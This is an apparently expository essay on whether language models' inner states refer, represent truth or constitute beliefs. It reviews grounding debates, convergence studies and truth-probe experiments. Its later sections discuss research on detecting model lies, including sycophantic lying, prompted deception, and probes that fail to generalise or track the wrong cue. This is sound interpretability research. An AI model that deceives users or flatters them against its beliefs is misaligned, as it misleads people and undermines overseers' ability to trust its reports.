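The emphasis on history has an odd consequence. Suppose a computer fills an untrained network with random numbers that happen to match a trained chatbot's weights exactly. The two networks would give the same answers, but according to Coelho Mollo and Millière, only the trained one would refer to anything. They accept this, as many defenders of teleosemantics accept the same conclusion about Swampman, and add that even brief further training could begin to give the copy's states a function.

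History also explains why Coelho Mollo and Millière think a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. In SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction, such as cleaning up a spilled drink, into steps that a robot can carry out. Nobody trained the language model further on whether the robot succeeded, so connecting it to the robot gave its states no new functions. They also consider CLIP, a model that learns from images as well as text, a poor candidate for reference. Their later blog post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, treats newer robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics differently, because training selects some of these models' states for helping actions succeed.

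Readers of the post were unconvinced. Wojciech Kryszak asked how a chatbot differs from an ordinary industrial controller, which people also adjust until it behaves well. By these two conditions, a chatbot and a controller may not differ in kind, and a well-adjusted controller could represent temperature. Reference is therefore fairly easy to achieve, but Coelho Mollo and Millière never claimed that it brings understanding. Cells in the visual cortex, for example, represent edges without knowing anything about them. The post also raises the possibility that a model's states have contents that don't match human concepts, in which case "dog" would be only an approximate translation.

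### A model of appropriate texts

Ruyant approaches the question through the word "model". A map lets its users draw conclusions about a city, and Ruyant asks what a language model lets its users draw conclusions about. On the view Ruyant defends, norms of appropriate use determine what a model represents, and these norms come from its makers, from institutions or from settled practice. Ruyant gives three reasons for thinking that people who treat a chatbot's output as a description of the world are misusing it, like someone who uses a map in the wrong city:

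1. Many tokens are only pieces of words. Some models cut "undesired" into "und", "es" and "ired", and nothing in the world corresponds to "es".
2. The training data are texts. A model trained on data about molecules represents molecules, so a model trained on texts should represent something linguistic.
3. The makers themselves call these systems models of language.

Ruyant concludes that a language model represents a class of appropriate texts, which its makers define by filtering the training data and adjusting the model's answers. On this account, a conversation with a chatbot is a kind of fiction in which the user imagines an exchange with a helpful assistant and the model computes how it would go. The fiction becomes real when someone uses the text, for example by sending an email or handing in an essay that the model wrote. A false answer isn't necessarily a defect, because the model's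 purpose doesn't include accuracy about the world.

Ruyant admits that the reasons are debatable. The first concerns input and output, but later layers can combine the pieces of a word, so a state there could stand for what the whole word stands for. The second would also imply that a weather model trained on thermometer readings is a model of thermometers. As for the third, developers who call their product a language model also train it to be factually accurate, and people consult it for facts. If developers and settled practice determine the norms, drawing conclusions about the world from a chatbot may already count as appropriate use.

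Ruyant's view and that of Coelho Mollo and Millière could also both be right, because they address different questions. A historical novel presents imagined conversations, but the novelist's notes on the street plan of Paris are about Paris. Likewise, a chatbot as a whole could represent possible texts to its users while some of its inner states, such as the Texas ones that Lindsey and colleagues edited, refer to real places.

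### Capitals and colours

Whether such states refer to places is partly an empirical question. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks whether language models could be just as successful without referential grounding. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) describes an experiment that could help answer that question.

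Researchers have found many structural correspondences between language models and the world. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that text-only models tend to have similar activations for words that name similar colours. The match with the colours was modest but statistically significant, and it could be a side effect of a match with how people use the words. People write similar things about similar colours, so activations that mirror the use of colour words will also mirror the colours to some extent. The models might rely only on the match with word use.

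Williams therefore asks two questions about any such correspondence. The first is whether anything in the model responds to the relations between its states, as a map reader responds to the distances between dots. There is some evidence that something in language models does. Jack Merullo and colleagues found that when a model answers a question about capitals, it adds a vector at certain layers that turns "Poland" into "Warsaw". When they added the same vector in other cases, "China" tended to become "Beijing" and "Somalia" to become "Mogadishu", though in 37 percent of cases the addition had no effect.

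The second question is whether the model succeeds because its states match the world, and the answer depends on what counts as success. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków, and for a while hardly anybody noticed. A model that continued "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" would give a false answer but still correctly predict what people write. According to Williams, a model's training history determines which standard applies, so "Warsaw" would be a success for a model trained only to predict text but a failure for a chatbot also trained to give true answers.

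The standard for the whole model still doesn't determine what its inner states represent. To predict what someone who knows little geography would write, a model might start from a country's actual capital and then adjust for the writer's likely mistakes, or it might use only statistics about which names occur together. The geographical facts and the statistics sometimes differ: "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", the actual capital. Williams proposes changing a layer's activations to match the facts more closely, separately changing them to match the statistics more closely, and comparing how much each change improves the model's performance.

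Yida Chen and colleagues have done part of this. They used probes to find directions for latitude and longitude in two models, then pushed the activations for city names towards or away from the correct coordinates. Pushing them away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, while pushing them closer helped only slightly. This is good evidence that the models use the geographical information. But as Williams notes, Chen and colleagues didn't make the same changes to word statistics for comparison. They also measured whether the answers were true, although the models had learned only to predict text.

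### Do models converge on reality?

Some researchers compare models with one another to look for evidence that the models are connected to the world. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues reported that as models become larger and more capable, their inner states become more alike, even when one model processes images and the other text. They proposed that the models are all approximating the same reality behind their data.

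Two models' activation vectors usually have different lengths and can't be compared number by number. Researchers therefore do much as in representational similarity analysis of brains. They give both models corresponding inputs, such as pictures and their captions, and compare the two tables of similarities between inputs. Here are some invented similarities for a dog, a wolf and a car, on a scale where 1 means that two vectors point the same way:

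| Pair | Image model | Language model A | Language model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and wolf | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Wolf and car | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Dog and car | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Model A's similarities match the image model's exactly, although their vectors may have no numbers in common. In Model B, the wolf is almost as similar to the car as to the dog. Yet the nearest neighbours are the same in all three models: the dog's is the wolf, the wolf's is the dog, and the car's is the wolf. A measure that only counts shared nearest neighbours therefore gives both language models a perfect score.

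Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the whole tables after adjusting for average similarity, and gives model A a score of 1 and model B a score of 0.91. Swapping model B's dog and wolf captions, so that they go with the wrong pictures, lowers its score only to 0.84. A raw score therefore means little unless one knows what score mismatched inputs would get.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this background level rises with the size of the models, for two reasons. One is width, the number of units in a layer. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated vectors are all about equally dissimilar, so two models' tables look alike even if the models are unrelated. For CKA, the background level grows roughly with the number of units divided by the number of inputs. If researchers instead compare each input's k nearest neighbours among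 n inputs, the expected overlap by chance is k/(n − 1) regardless of width, which is only 1 percent for 10 neighbours among 1,001 inputs.

The other reason is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each offer 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers offer 2,304, so the deeper pair has more chances of getting a high score by luck.

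To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle one model's inputs many times and recalculate the score each time. When they search for the best pair of layers, they repeat the whole search after every shuffle. They count a real score only if it exceeds a threshold that scores from shuffled inputs rarely reach, then rescale it so that the maximum is still 1. With a threshold of 0.4, for example, a raw score of 0.55 becomes (0.55 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4) = 0.25.

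After this correction, the convergence in measures of overall structure, such as CKA, largely disappeared. Image and language models still agreed significantly about which inputs are neighbours, but not about how far apart the neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods. In the invented example, the image model agrees with model B in this way. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) ranks the ways two models can agree from weak to strong. It finds that Huh and colleagues claim one of the strongest kinds of agreement but rely on evidence for one of the weakest, shared neighbours.

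Landau and Keren argue that better evidence of convergence still wouldn't show what models' states are about. Even if two models had identical tables of similarities, Model A's state for the dog caption could be about dogs, photographs of dogs or the word "dog". This is the disjunction problem again, and comparing more models doesn't solve it. Landau and Keren recommend asking what the states do in particular tasks, and they point to research on networks' internal mechanisms as a way to find out.

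Landau and Keren also describe the corrected results as a practical example of the disjunction problem, which seems a stretch. Gröger and colleagues measured accidental resemblance between two models, and the disjunction problem would remain even if no resemblance were accidental. More persuasively, Landau and Keren separate two readings of the Platonic hypothesis. On the modest reading, models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever produces their data. On the ambitious reading, they converge on the structure of reality itself, which Huh and colleagues suggest when they compare their idea to the view that successful scientific theories gradually reveal how the world is.

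### Good predictions from a bad map

Even the modest reading assumes that a model which predicts its data well has learned something about the process that produces them. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and others tested this assumption with models trained on turn-by-turn directions from taxi rides in Manhattan. The models almost always proposed legal turns and usually reached the destination. But when the researchers closed about 1 percent of the streets, accuracy fell from nearly 100 percent to 67 percent. A map they reconstructed from one model's routes contained streets that don't exist, some passing over others.

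Vafa and colleagues reported a similar result in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, the 2025 paper that also tested Othello models. They trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it a little more to predict the forces on the planets, which follow from Newton's law of gravitation. The formulas that best fit its force predictions made no physical sense and differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

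As with Othello, the further training shows what a model learns most readily, so this test could miss information that the model contains. Failing to find the forces also doesn't mean that the model's states are only about numbers in a list. Johannes Kepler accurately described the planets' orbits decades before Newton explained them, and his descriptions were still about planets. The taxi results are stronger evidence against the idea that good prediction requires an accurate model of the world, because we would expect a good predictor of routes to have a street map.

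### Many keys for one lock

If models can predict well without recovering the process behind their data, their similarity to one another needs another explanation. Gröger and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes it to shared training data, similar training objectives and scale. This is very plausible for two language models, since both are trained on much of the same internet text. Their similarity therefore doesn't independently confirm that either has recovered the process behind that text.

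That explanation works less well for the agreement between image and language models, because an image model may not have been trained on any text. Dogs and wolves look alike, which is one reason people write similar things about them, although people's choices about what to photograph and write about may also contribute to the agreement. The shared neighbourhoods are therefore decent evidence that text carries information about which things in the world resemble each other. It doesn't follow that a model's states refer to those things, because a state can carry information without having the function of carrying it.

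Radical constructivists could accept most of this. They hold that knowledge only has to be viable, meaning that it works within the constraints met so far, and learning to predict text fits that description almost perfectly. Training compares each prediction with the next token, never with the things the text describes. The taxi models are an even better example, since they fitted nearly every ordinary ride with a map that didn't match Manhattan. Constructivists do have to explain why models converge, because on their view many different representations could work. They can point out that the models learn similar tasks from the same human writing, so the similarity reflects this shared training as much as it reflects the world.

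Constructivists would dispute Vafa and others' claim that the models' streets are wrong about Manhattan itself, because the researchers only compared the models' routes with the street map, which is another human construction. That is true, but the mismatch with the map affected how well the models performed. The imaginary streets did little harm on ordinary rides and a great deal on detours, so a model that has to handle many kinds of detour has less freedom to be wrong about the streets. Even a perfect set of streets, though, would also fit any other city with the same layout. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, the models' states could be about Manhattan only because the rides in the training data took place there and training selected the states for keeping track of its streets.

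## What follows from saying that a model represents, believes or knows something?

Suppose a language model reads "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and researchers say that layer 20 represents that the statement is false. They could be making any of five claims.

| Claim | What would count against it | What a safety researcher could build on it |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can decode the falsehood from layer 20 | The probe fails on new statements | A warning for false statements like those in the probe's training data |
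| The model uses what the probe decodes | Changing the state leaves the answers as they were | A way to correct answers by editing the state |
| The state can be wrong | Errors in the state don't explain errors in the answers | A tool for tracing a false answer to the mistake behind it |
| The model believes that the statement is false | The state depends on the wording, topic or task | A lie detector that works in new situations |
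| The model represents its own belief | Its reports about itself need only information about Australia | A way to question the model about its beliefs |

The claims about decoding, use and error apply Harding's three criteria, and the facts about Australia determine what counts as an error. Calling the state a belief also implies that it tracks truth across different kinds of sentences. A model that represents its own belief also has a state about the model itself.

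To detect lies, researchers must claim that the model has beliefs, because lying means saying something one believes to be false. When a model tells a user that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it has made an honest mistake if layer 20 marks the statement as true, but it may be lying if layer 20 marks it as false. Whether today's models have the mental states needed for lying is one of the open questions that Williams and colleagues say philosophers could help answer.

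A probe can decode a statement's truth perfectly even when the model's answers don't reflect it. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared probes with the models' answers in six base models, which are trained only to predict text, and in the assistants made from them by post-training. For statements with and without "not", probes decoded truth at or near the maximum score in every model, but several base models answered poorly until post-training repaired their answers. Laubrock swapped states between the two versions of four models and found that, from the middle layers on, the repair lay in the positions after the statement, where the question appears in the prompt.

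Post-training can also make answers worse. When the question was whether a person or an AI had written a German text, probes could tell, but the models' answers became less sensitive to the difference on average. In both cases a probe's success was a poor guide to what the model would say. (A base model that answers badly may still use the information for something else, such as continuing the text.)

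### How well do truth probes generalise?

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) recount in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that the training data contained no negations. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent. Training the probes on some other negated sentences didn't solve the problem.

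Later studies mostly report AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that ranks every pair the wrong way round scores 0. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". The probes scored nearly 1 from layer 4 onward, but on negated sentences those from layers 4 to 10 scored about 0.

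This could happen if an early layer records only whether the city and the country go together, as +1 or −1. A probe trained on plain sentences would learn that +1 means true. It would then label "Paris is not in France" (+1) as true and "Paris is not in Australia" (−1) as false. It would get every negated sentence wrong, even though it was perfect on its training data. In the middle layers, probes trained on plain sentences did well on negated ones too, so the model apparently combines the fact with the "not" only after several layers.

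Probes had difficulty with harder statements even in late layers. One task was to check claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of cities. On lists of five cities, a probe trained on lists of two scored 0.57, while a probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82, so the information was there but along a different direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact, the truth direction also changed, and in many layers it was almost at right angles to the direction found without the question.

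When a probe fails, the cause may be the language model rather than the probe. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that whether a probe works on negated statements depends more on the model than on the type of probe. To separate the two causes, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained new probes on statements they had altered by adding typos, negating them, changing the word order or translating them into French and Spanish. On simple statements, probes for Llama 3.1 8B initially scored 0.96 or higher, but scores fell as the text became less like the models' training data. The model's own true-or-false judgements deteriorated faster than the probes' scores.

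Models also mishandle negation in their answers. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent models repeated their original answer after the prompt was negated in 37 to 71 percent of cases, for example by giving "Madrid" as a city that is not the capital of Spain. An accurate probe of an inconsistent model should give inconsistent readings, so a probe that fails on negated sentences isn't necessarily a bad probe.

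### Catching lies

Safety researchers care more about models that mislead their users than about negated statements about geography. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) mainly reports experiments that probe Llama 3.3 70B on statements about definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on one type of statement scored above 0.95 on that type and did well on the other four, but they scored only about 0.55 on two new kinds of lie.

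The first was sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. The researchers asked the model a science or mathematics question, then asked again with an invented biography of a user who claimed expertise and favoured some answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted this as a lie, which is debatable. A person who learns that an expert disagrees may sincerely change their mind, and if the model did the same, a probe that found no lie would be correct. Whether the model lied depends on what it believed after reading the biography, which is what the probe was supposed to reveal.

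For the other kind, the model was prompted to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user would then expect false statements, so true ones counted as lies. A probe that tracked literal truth should score close to 0 on these data, and one that tracked honesty towards the user should score close to 1. A score near 0.5 suggests the probes tracked neither consistently.

A probe trained on all the types together did well on all of them, so the model contains directions that cover ordinary falsehoods and both kinds of lie. This is encouraging for lie detection, but a developer can't collect examples of a kind of lie that nobody has thought of yet. Probes trained on ordinary statements also generalized less well to sycophantic lies after post-training, scoring 0.74 in the base version of the 70B model and 0.62 in the chat version.

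A lie detector can also appear to generalise for the wrong reason. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe for a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, that researchers trained on lies about one subject and tested on lies about others. Every lie came from a prompt inviting the model to play a fiction game, while the honest answers came from short, direct questions. The probe may therefore have learned to recognise the game rather than lying. A stricter test would elicit the test lies in a different way from the training lies.

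A lie detector also has to allow for statements about which a model has no belief either way. According to *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), probes limited to the labels "true" and "false" often confidently assign one of them to statements that are neither. Probes with more than two labels did substantially better.

### From a truth value to a belief

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) argues that researchers should look for a model's propositional attitudes. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that it is hot outside, and an attitude is a way of relating to it, such as believing it, wanting it to be true, supposing it or giving it a probability of 0.5. A list of active concepts doesn't show which proposition a model represents. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active,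 the model could be representing that it should kill humans or that it should not. Researchers also need to identify the attitude, since a model that believes an earthquake has happened is very different from one that has an earthquake as its goal.

Chalmers proposes a long-term project called thought logging, in which a second system would list a model's most important attitudes as they change. In his chess example, the log records the goal of winning, then a judgement, with probability 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move, and finally the move. Such a log would be very useful for safety because it would distinguish a model's goals from its expectations.

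Existing methods provide only parts of this. Probes need examples that researchers already know to be true or false, and it is unclear how to train one for goals. Sparse autoencoders can find concepts that nobody thought to look for, but they rarely show how concepts combine into a proposition. Many models write out their reasoning in whole sentences, but those sentences often misdescribe how the model reached its answer. Researchers can also edit a stored fact, so that a model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome and advises tourists to fly there. Yet the edited model may not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", which someone with that belief would find easy.

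"Belief" suggests a mind, and many people deny that language models have one. Chalmers avoids this dispute by defining generalised attitudes that need no mind. He suggests that even a thermostat can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and aim for 70. This definition lets research continue, but it makes "the model has a belief-like attitude" a much weaker claim than most readers would expect. A lie detector depends on whether the state functions as a belief.

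Herrmann and Levinstein describe that work with four conditions, which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

1. Accuracy: the state is mostly right about statements on which the model should know the truth.
2. Coherence: it respects logic and doesn't depend on wording. If it marks "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as false, it should mark "Sydney is not the capital of Australia" as true.
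3. Uniformity: the same method reads it for cities, numbers and job applicants.
4. Use: the model relies on it, as one relies on a belief, in deciding what to write.

They include uniformity partly because it helps researchers. If a model tracked truth differently for each subject, they would still accept that it has beliefs in some sense, but researchers couldn't read off its beliefs about a new subject.

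Accuracy alone can't identify belief, because on any usable set of test statements, truth correlates with other properties, such as being something most Westerners believe. Researchers can test coherence, unlike accuracy, without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model should give "even" and "odd" probabilities that add up to 1. However, "most Westerners believe this" can be nearly as coherent as "this is true".

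To test whether a model uses an internal state as a belief, Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking it what to take out in the rain: an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers then shift the model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that state as a belief. This test is harder than editing a model's representation of an Othello board, because a belief can affect almost any answer and its effect depends on the model's goal, with true beliefs being useful even when that goal is to deceive.

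The results of Ying and colleagues suggest that uniformity and use can conflict. Pushing activations along directions specific to one type of statement made the model more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while pushing along the general direction made its performance slightly worse. The general direction is the one that would suit a lie detector, but there is little sign that the model relies on it. None of the directions they tested clearly meets every requirement for a belief.

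Sceptics object that a language model can't believe anything because it only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means of achieving it. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, and people keep track of the truth about many things because that helps them do it. The reply shows that a word predictor could have beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for dispositions to act as well as inner representations.

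Saying that a model *knows* a statement is false also implies that the statement is false and that the model isn't right by luck. A probe can't establish that the statement is false, because it measures only the model's internal state. Researchers often use "knows" for any correct information they can decode, but by that standard the base models in Laubrock's study knew things that their answers didn't reflect.

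### Who has the belief?

The sentence "the model believes this" attributes the belief to the whole model. In a summary of *Representation and Agency*, Shea argues that an agent must have some unity of purpose. For example, someone at a buffet may want both to eat a lot and to keep their friends' respect. To achieve either, they have to weigh the two goals in a fairly stable way, because if they put food first one moment and reputation the next, each action will undo the last.

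Researchers who look for real inner states can establish them one at a time, so they may find sophisticated goals and plans without asking whether these fit together. Shea thinks that coherence, and mechanisms that maintain it, should count toward how much of an agent a system is. A system with more complex ways of choosing actions needs such mechanisms more, because it has more ways to work against itself.

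Shea's argument affects what anyone can predict from the claim that layer 20 represents a falsehood. The claim itself can still be true, because one state can represent a falsehood whatever the other states do. An entry in Chalmers's log that lists "win this game" as a goal helps to predict the next ten moves only if the model keeps that goal and weighs it consistently against others. Likewise, if a model treats a statement as false when asked directly but as true when the user seems to be an expert, "the model believes it is false" may be true of the model in one conversation but not in general.

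### Does the model represent its own belief?

A model that represents itself as believing something about Australia's capital has what philosophers call a higher-order representation, a state about the model's own mental state. Patrick Butlin, a philosopher at the nonprofit Eleos AI Research, has examined whether language models have such representations, which could explain how models describe and predict their own behaviour. According to Sprevak and Fallon, he finds prima facie evidence that they do, but doesn't consider it conclusive. *Higher-order theories of consciousness* (Weisberg and Rosenthal, 2025) introduces theories on which a mental state is conscious when its owner is aware of being in it. On these theories, whether models have higher-order representations bears on whether they could be conscious.

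A system can often talk about its own state by using that state. The forum post *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs* gives the example of an animal trained to make a sound when it sees red. Shown a red apple, the animal could be responding to its experience of red or just to the apple. Similarly, a model asked whether it believes that Sydney is the capital can answer by considering whether Sydney is the capital, without examining its own beliefs.

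Lindsey's experiments with added concepts are designed to avoid this. As *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the model has to say whether it notices an unexpected thought, not what it is thinking about. An added concept of bread could directly make a model talk about bread, but wouldn't by itself make it say "yes". The paper still calls this evidence indirect and says it doesn't demonstrate the higher-order states themselves.

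*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have privileged access to their own behaviour, though success on one task didn't simply carry over to others. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out a weakness in tests that compare a model's predictions about itself with another model's predictions about it. Differences in training data alone could make each model better at predicting itself.

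A more direct test would be to look for a state that researchers can change without changing the belief it is about. Suppose that after such a change, the model still answers "Canberra" to every question about Australia's capital but reports that it believes the capital is Sydney. The altered state would be a good candidate for a representation of the belief. Zakharova argues in *Missing the Subject* that a model could represent its own states and use these representations to guide its behaviour without introspecting in the full sense. A safety researcher could still use such a state, for example to check whether a model's reports about itself depend on it.

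### Is the structure in the network or in the description?

Researchers can agree on all the experiments and still disagree about whether they have discovered a belief or only found a useful way to describe the model. Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, tried to identify which view papers on neural networks take for granted, using three questions:

1. Does the paper treat units and features as things in their own right, or only as positions in a structure? If only as positions, its view is eliminative structuralism.
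2. If they are things in their own right, do people impose the structure or discover it? If they impose it, the view is structural idealism.
3. If they discover it, is it a pattern in the physical world or an abstract mathematical object? The first answer is structural realism and the second is non-eliminative structuralism.

Culcu classified three of five papers as idealist, one as eliminative, one as non-eliminative and none as realist. This is weak evidence about the field, since Culcu classified the papers alone and chose them partly because a single researcher could follow them. Culcu's reading of the best-known paper, by Zachary Lipton, is also doubtful. Lipton says that people want interpretability when a model's training objective doesn't match their real goals, and Culcu infers that he regards the structure as a human construction. But people can have practical reasons to look for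 something that exists independently of them, as when a doctor orders an X-ray of a broken bone.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend a view much closer to realism. They compare features to subatomic particles, which researchers cannot see but posit to explain what they can. They hypothesise that a trained network contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers can extract. A proposed explanation is faithful if its steps match the network's activations at each layer as well as its outputs. For example, if a network multiplies 6 by 7 by adding seven sixes, the explanation that it looks up the answer in a table is unfaithful, even though it predicts the correct output.

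This is a useful standard, and a truth probe alone doesn't meet it, because it describes no steps. Calling the network's inner process an explanation is less convincing. A volcano contains the causes of its eruption, but a geologist has to work out the explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could answer that a network, unlike a volcano, has compressed patterns in its training data, and that good explanations also compress. But they admit that compression isn't enough for understanding, so their project also needs what they call Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand how networks generalise. Anthropic's team has had difficulty explaining models completely, which is a reason to doubt the conjecture but doesn't refute it.

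The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered an account of belief that doesn't depend on finding anything inside the system. Taking the intentional stance towards a chess computer means predicting its moves by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules. On the interpretive view that Dennett inspired, a system has beliefs if its behaviour fits such assumptions. Egan's view that content is a gloss also gives the interpreter a role, but she still wants a theory of the underlying mechanism. According to Chalmers, purely behavioural approaches have gradually lost favour to ones like that of David Lewis, who asked how all the physical facts about a person would determine that person's beliefs. For a network, the corresponding facts include its weights and activations, which researchers can record almost completely.

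In the Sydney example, an interpretivist would say the model believes that Sydney isn't the capital if attributing this belief to it best explains what it says across many conversations, including those in which it flatters an expert. This view already requires some coherence, because only fairly coherent behaviour supports such an explanation. A realist also requires an inner state that functions as the belief, and would deny that the model has such a state if its answers came from thousands of unrelated rules.

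Interpretivists and realists will usually agree about what a model will say. They disagree about a model whose answers appear honest in every test while some inner state marks a few of them as false. An interpretivist can treat that state as a clue to how the model might behave later, while a realist who has checked that the model uses the state as a belief will conclude that the model is already lying.
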